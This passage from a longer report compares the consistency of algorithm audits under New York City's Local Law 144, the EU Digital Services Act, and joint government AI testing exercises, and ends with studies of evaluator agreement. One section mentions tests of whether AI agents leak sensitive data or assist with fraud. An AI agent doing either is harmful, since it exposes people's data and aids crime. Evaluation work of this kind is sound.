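New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions, if the employer gives the result enough weight. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

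The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

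Because the rules give a formula, this is close to a pure checklist audit, the kind on which auditors should usually agree. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. In 54 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This is impossible under the city's definition, which divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group. Most of these cases arose because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules let them leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. In this invented example, group C falls below that threshold.

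| Group | Share of applicants | Selection rate | Ratio if C can be the comparison | Ratio if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| B | 38.5% | 42% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| C | 1.5% | 60% | 1.00 | 1.20 |

For the same applicants and the same tool, Group B falls below the 0.8 threshold under one reading of the rule and above it under the other.

The auditors' data varied even more. Auditors may use artificial test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16 percent of the reports did. In some of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so the results had nothing to do with the tool. In 83 percent of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants had belonged to the group in question, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28 percent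 if they had resembled the other applicants.

A formula therefore makes auditors consistent only if the rules also specify its inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on a checklist alone. It doesn't show how often two auditors would disagree about the same tool, because each auditor examined different tools.

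### Audits that nobody can find

Employers also influence which audits the public sees. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law or had nothing to disclose. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

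The published audits were mostly favorable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Unfavorable results do sometimes become public, since Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits in their larger collection.

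Auditors working for the plants in Gujarat left out the bad readings. Employers in New York could get the same effect by withholding an accurate report. The Illinois law mostly prevents this, since developers there can't keep an audit private.

### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. Staff of the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how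 companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which performs these audits.

This is the closest thing so far to a paired review of algorithm audits, because two public bodies applied the same law to the same documents. But the gap between their findings probably reflects a difference in effort more than in judgment. The department didn't use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both, while the Comptroller's staff were looking for failings in the department's work. The 17 problems were also only potential ones, and several may concern the same company.

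The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and it declined to investigate all 17. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part.

The comparison strongly suggests that a checklist doesn't make reviews more consistent if reviewers don't use it, but it is weak evidence of how much two careful reviewers would differ. It also supports the prediction that overseers will get lopsided feedback. The city relied mostly on complaints to find violations, yet 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

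### The audits of Europe's largest platforms

Audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, more closely resemble those Illinois will require. Every platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor each year. Some of the duties these companies have under the law are specific, such as telling people who report illegal content what the company decided. Others are open-ended, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" like the spread of illegal content or harm to children. For each duty, the auditor either gives an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, or declines to conclude.

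Platforms published 19 audits in late 2024 and 23 in late 2025, and the 2026 reports were still appearing in early December. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that many of these firms already had business relationships with the platforms. In the other two audits, FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

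KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the verdicts in those reports. KPMG itself conducts audits under the Act, but its counts come from published reports.

| Opinions on individual duties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Only 6 percent of these opinions were negative in 2025, but 19 of the 23 platforms got a negative overall verdict. Readers learn little about any one company from an overall verdict that nearly every company fails, and legislators who want one opinion on "substantial compliance" could face the same problem.

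Auditors also reached their overall verdicts in different ways. In the 2025 round, X had no negative opinion on any single duty, but its new auditor, BDO, still gave it a negative overall verdict because the European Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram were also under many investigations, so their auditor issued no overall verdict. This is a single comparison, but it is close to what the bank studies predict, since examiners who agree on a bank's components can still disagree on its composite rating.

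### One duty, several tests

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors tested the same legal duties at four platforms in the 2024 round. The table shows the evidence the auditors cited.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change what drives their recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
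| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Validated the sorting of minors from adults, without giving an error rate | Accepted the age that users state | Withheld an opinion on the broader duty to protect minors |
| Don't target ads using sensitive personal data | Advertisers can choose only from an approved list | Advertisers are responsible under their contracts | Tested whether the system blocks banned keywords |

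These tests could easily lead to different verdicts on the same platform. An auditor who accepts stated ages will pass a platform with many children who lied about theirs, while one who tests how the platform sorts users by age might not. EY tested YouTube differently from Meta's two platforms, so a firm's standards don't guarantee uniform tests even among its own clients.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its testing, while YouTube received positive conclusions for claims without supporting statistics. If this pattern holds generally, an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to look hard for gaps in the evidence.

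The comparison covers only the public versions of four reports, and what auditors wrote may differ from what they did. Some differences between the audits are reasonable. For example, Meta had stopped showing ads to users it identified as minors, which made the question of profiling simpler. The findings are moderately strong evidence that auditors choose different tests, and weaker evidence that these differences changed the verdicts.

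### Standards from the client, silence from the auditor

With no common standard, auditors often used the client's own definitions. Daniel Holznagel, a legal commentator who read most of the 2024 reports, found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) that EY had agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on what the law means. Where the DSA requires decisions on users' complaints to be "timely", EY used Facebook's own definition of 72 hours. He found no case in which EY told Facebook that its reading of the law was inadequate. In Illinois, developers will write most of the standard themselves, so auditors will mostly apply the client's definitions even without such a contract.

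Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law themselves. He accepts that this would make their verdicts more subjective but considers that an advantage, because competing interpretations can help build a consensus. His argument depends on someone settling the disagreements, as higher courts do for lower ones. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, argues that without clear standards, an audit's effectiveness depends on which firm conducts it.

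Auditors mostly avoided disagreement on the hardest questions by withholding their opinions. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised members to do this in many cases where the Commission was already investigating a duty. EY withheld opinions on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook. KPMG withheld them on AliExpress's risk duties in 2024, and the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Auditors officially explain that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

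When auditors gave an opinion on systemic risks, they mostly checked procedures. The DSA requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact. Three different firms audited AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, and all three recommended clearer policies on when to carry out this assessment. None said whether a particular feature had needed one. In the 2024 round, only X got a negative opinion on its risk duties.

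Auditors were tougher on duties they could check. In 2025, 43 percent of the reports were negative on the duty to notify people about decisions promptly and explain how to challenge them.

The bank evidence suggested that auditors would disagree most on open questions. The DSA audits suggest that auditors hired by the companies they audit may instead agree on these questions by declining to judge them. This evidence is fairly strong because it comes from nearly all the auditors in the market. Agreement between AI audit firms would therefore not be reassuring by itself.

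A better standard may be starting to help with one duty, protecting minors. The Commission published guidelines for this in July 2025, and most platforms now measure themselves against them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

### X changes its auditor

FTI ignored the industry group's advice when it audited X in 2024. It was the only auditor in that round to give negative opinions on a platform's risk duties, and it described basic gaps in how X had assessed its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising. X claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data separately but did not produce the assessment. X also refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might later disagree with them.

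X then hired BDO, which followed the advice and withheld its conclusions where the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 platforms that had published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. The evidence on charter switching predicted this sequence, in which a harsh report is followed by a change of supervisor and then a milder report. Albert takes the switch as a sign that X wanted an auditor who would withhold judgment.

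This is only one case, though, and as Holznagel notes, FTI may have judged X harshly because X was less compliant than other platforms. FTI also rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in 2025 and 2026, so Pornhub evidently kept its critical auditor. Pornhub's ratings are weak evidence that FTI is a strict firm, because Pornhub openly refuses to verify ages across its site and other auditors might well have failed it too.

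Verdicts can also change sharply without a change of auditor. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024, but in 2025, with the same auditor, it had the highest share of any platform, at 23 percent. The published reports don't show whether its compliance got worse or its auditor's standards changed. The fall in negative opinions across all platforms, from 11 to 6 percent, is ambiguous in the same way. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who all work at KPMG, interpret it as measurable improvement in compliance in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Some of the fall probably does reflect better compliance, but bank ratings have also improved during periods when supervisors were merely becoming more lenient.

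Gerchick and colleagues found 13 audit reports for New York employers from 2023 with a matching report from 2024, and almost all of the later ones came from the same auditor. The law sets no pass mark and employers can keep a bad result off their website, so they have little reason to shop for a lenient auditor. Together with the case of X, this weakly supports the prediction that companies will shop more when a bad report would hurt them more.

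### Governments test the same models

Several governments have AI institutes that test models, and these institutes run joint exercises on shared sets of tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In one exercise, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led work on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third exercise, which covered AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Participants tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and how capable they were at cyberattacks. Three members of the network ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's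 *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The way a test was scored could change its result. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* reports that human and automated scoring could be inconsistent, because opinions differed about a task and its context. Two judges who read the same record of an agent's actions can disagree about whether it leaked data, because they have to decide how sensitive the data was and who was entitled to see it. Singapore and South Korea followed up with a joint test that used more realistic tasks.

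Solarova and colleagues cite research on social media showing that the settings of a test account or the length of each session can change the conclusions about how an algorithm behaves.

These results show that a test can be hard to repeat even on the same model, because scoring it can take judgment. The institutes were also trying to align their methods, so rival audit firms that don't share methods will probably differ more. The evidence is qualitative and gives little indication of how often such differences would change a verdict.

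### How often evaluators agree

A few recent studies measured how much evaluators disagree. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored how AI developers report on social impacts. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors graded the strength of security controls, such as scans for software flaws. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts rated an AI's answers.

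| What the judges scored | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on social impacts, 390 items | 16 volunteers, two per item | Same score on 85.4% of items |
| Security controls, 30 cases | 2 assessors | Same score on 60% of cases |
| AI answers on mental health | 3 experts | About 27% of the variation reflected real differences between answers |

Agreement seems to fall as the task requires more judgment, although the measures aren't directly comparable. For comparison, state and federal agencies rating the same bank at the same time agreed in 72 percent of cases.

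In the studies of reporting and security, about 96 percent of scores were within one step of each other on a four-step scale. Even a one-step difference in a bank's rating, however, can change how supervisors treat it.

The security assessors disagreed mostly when a document described a practice but nothing in the software showed that anyone enforced it. Illinois auditors will face the same problem whenever a safety framework promises a practice that leaves no evidence. With only 30 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 75 percent.

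The mental health experts disagreed most on the answers with the highest stakes. They agreed least on whether the AI respected proper boundaries and gave suitable ethical warnings, where real differences between answers explained only about 9 percent of the variation in ratings. Averaging all three experts' ratings raised that only to 22 percent. The disagreements were systematic, because the experts had different views of what an AI should do for a person in distress. Neither training them on a common form nor averaging the ratings of a panel of three would resolve that. Of these studies, this one most strongly supports the prediction that evaluators will disagree most where judgment matters most, although clinical advice differs from corporate governance.

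Outside groups also publish ratings of developers' safety frameworks, but nobody seems to have measured how closely different groups' ratings of the same developers agree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each framework against a detailed checklist and acknowledges that reasonable evaluators might disagree about some passages. The checklist covers whether a framework contains a commitment but not how good the commitment is. Two evaluators could therefore agree that a developer has promised an outside audit even if the auditor it chose lacked the expertise to carry one out.
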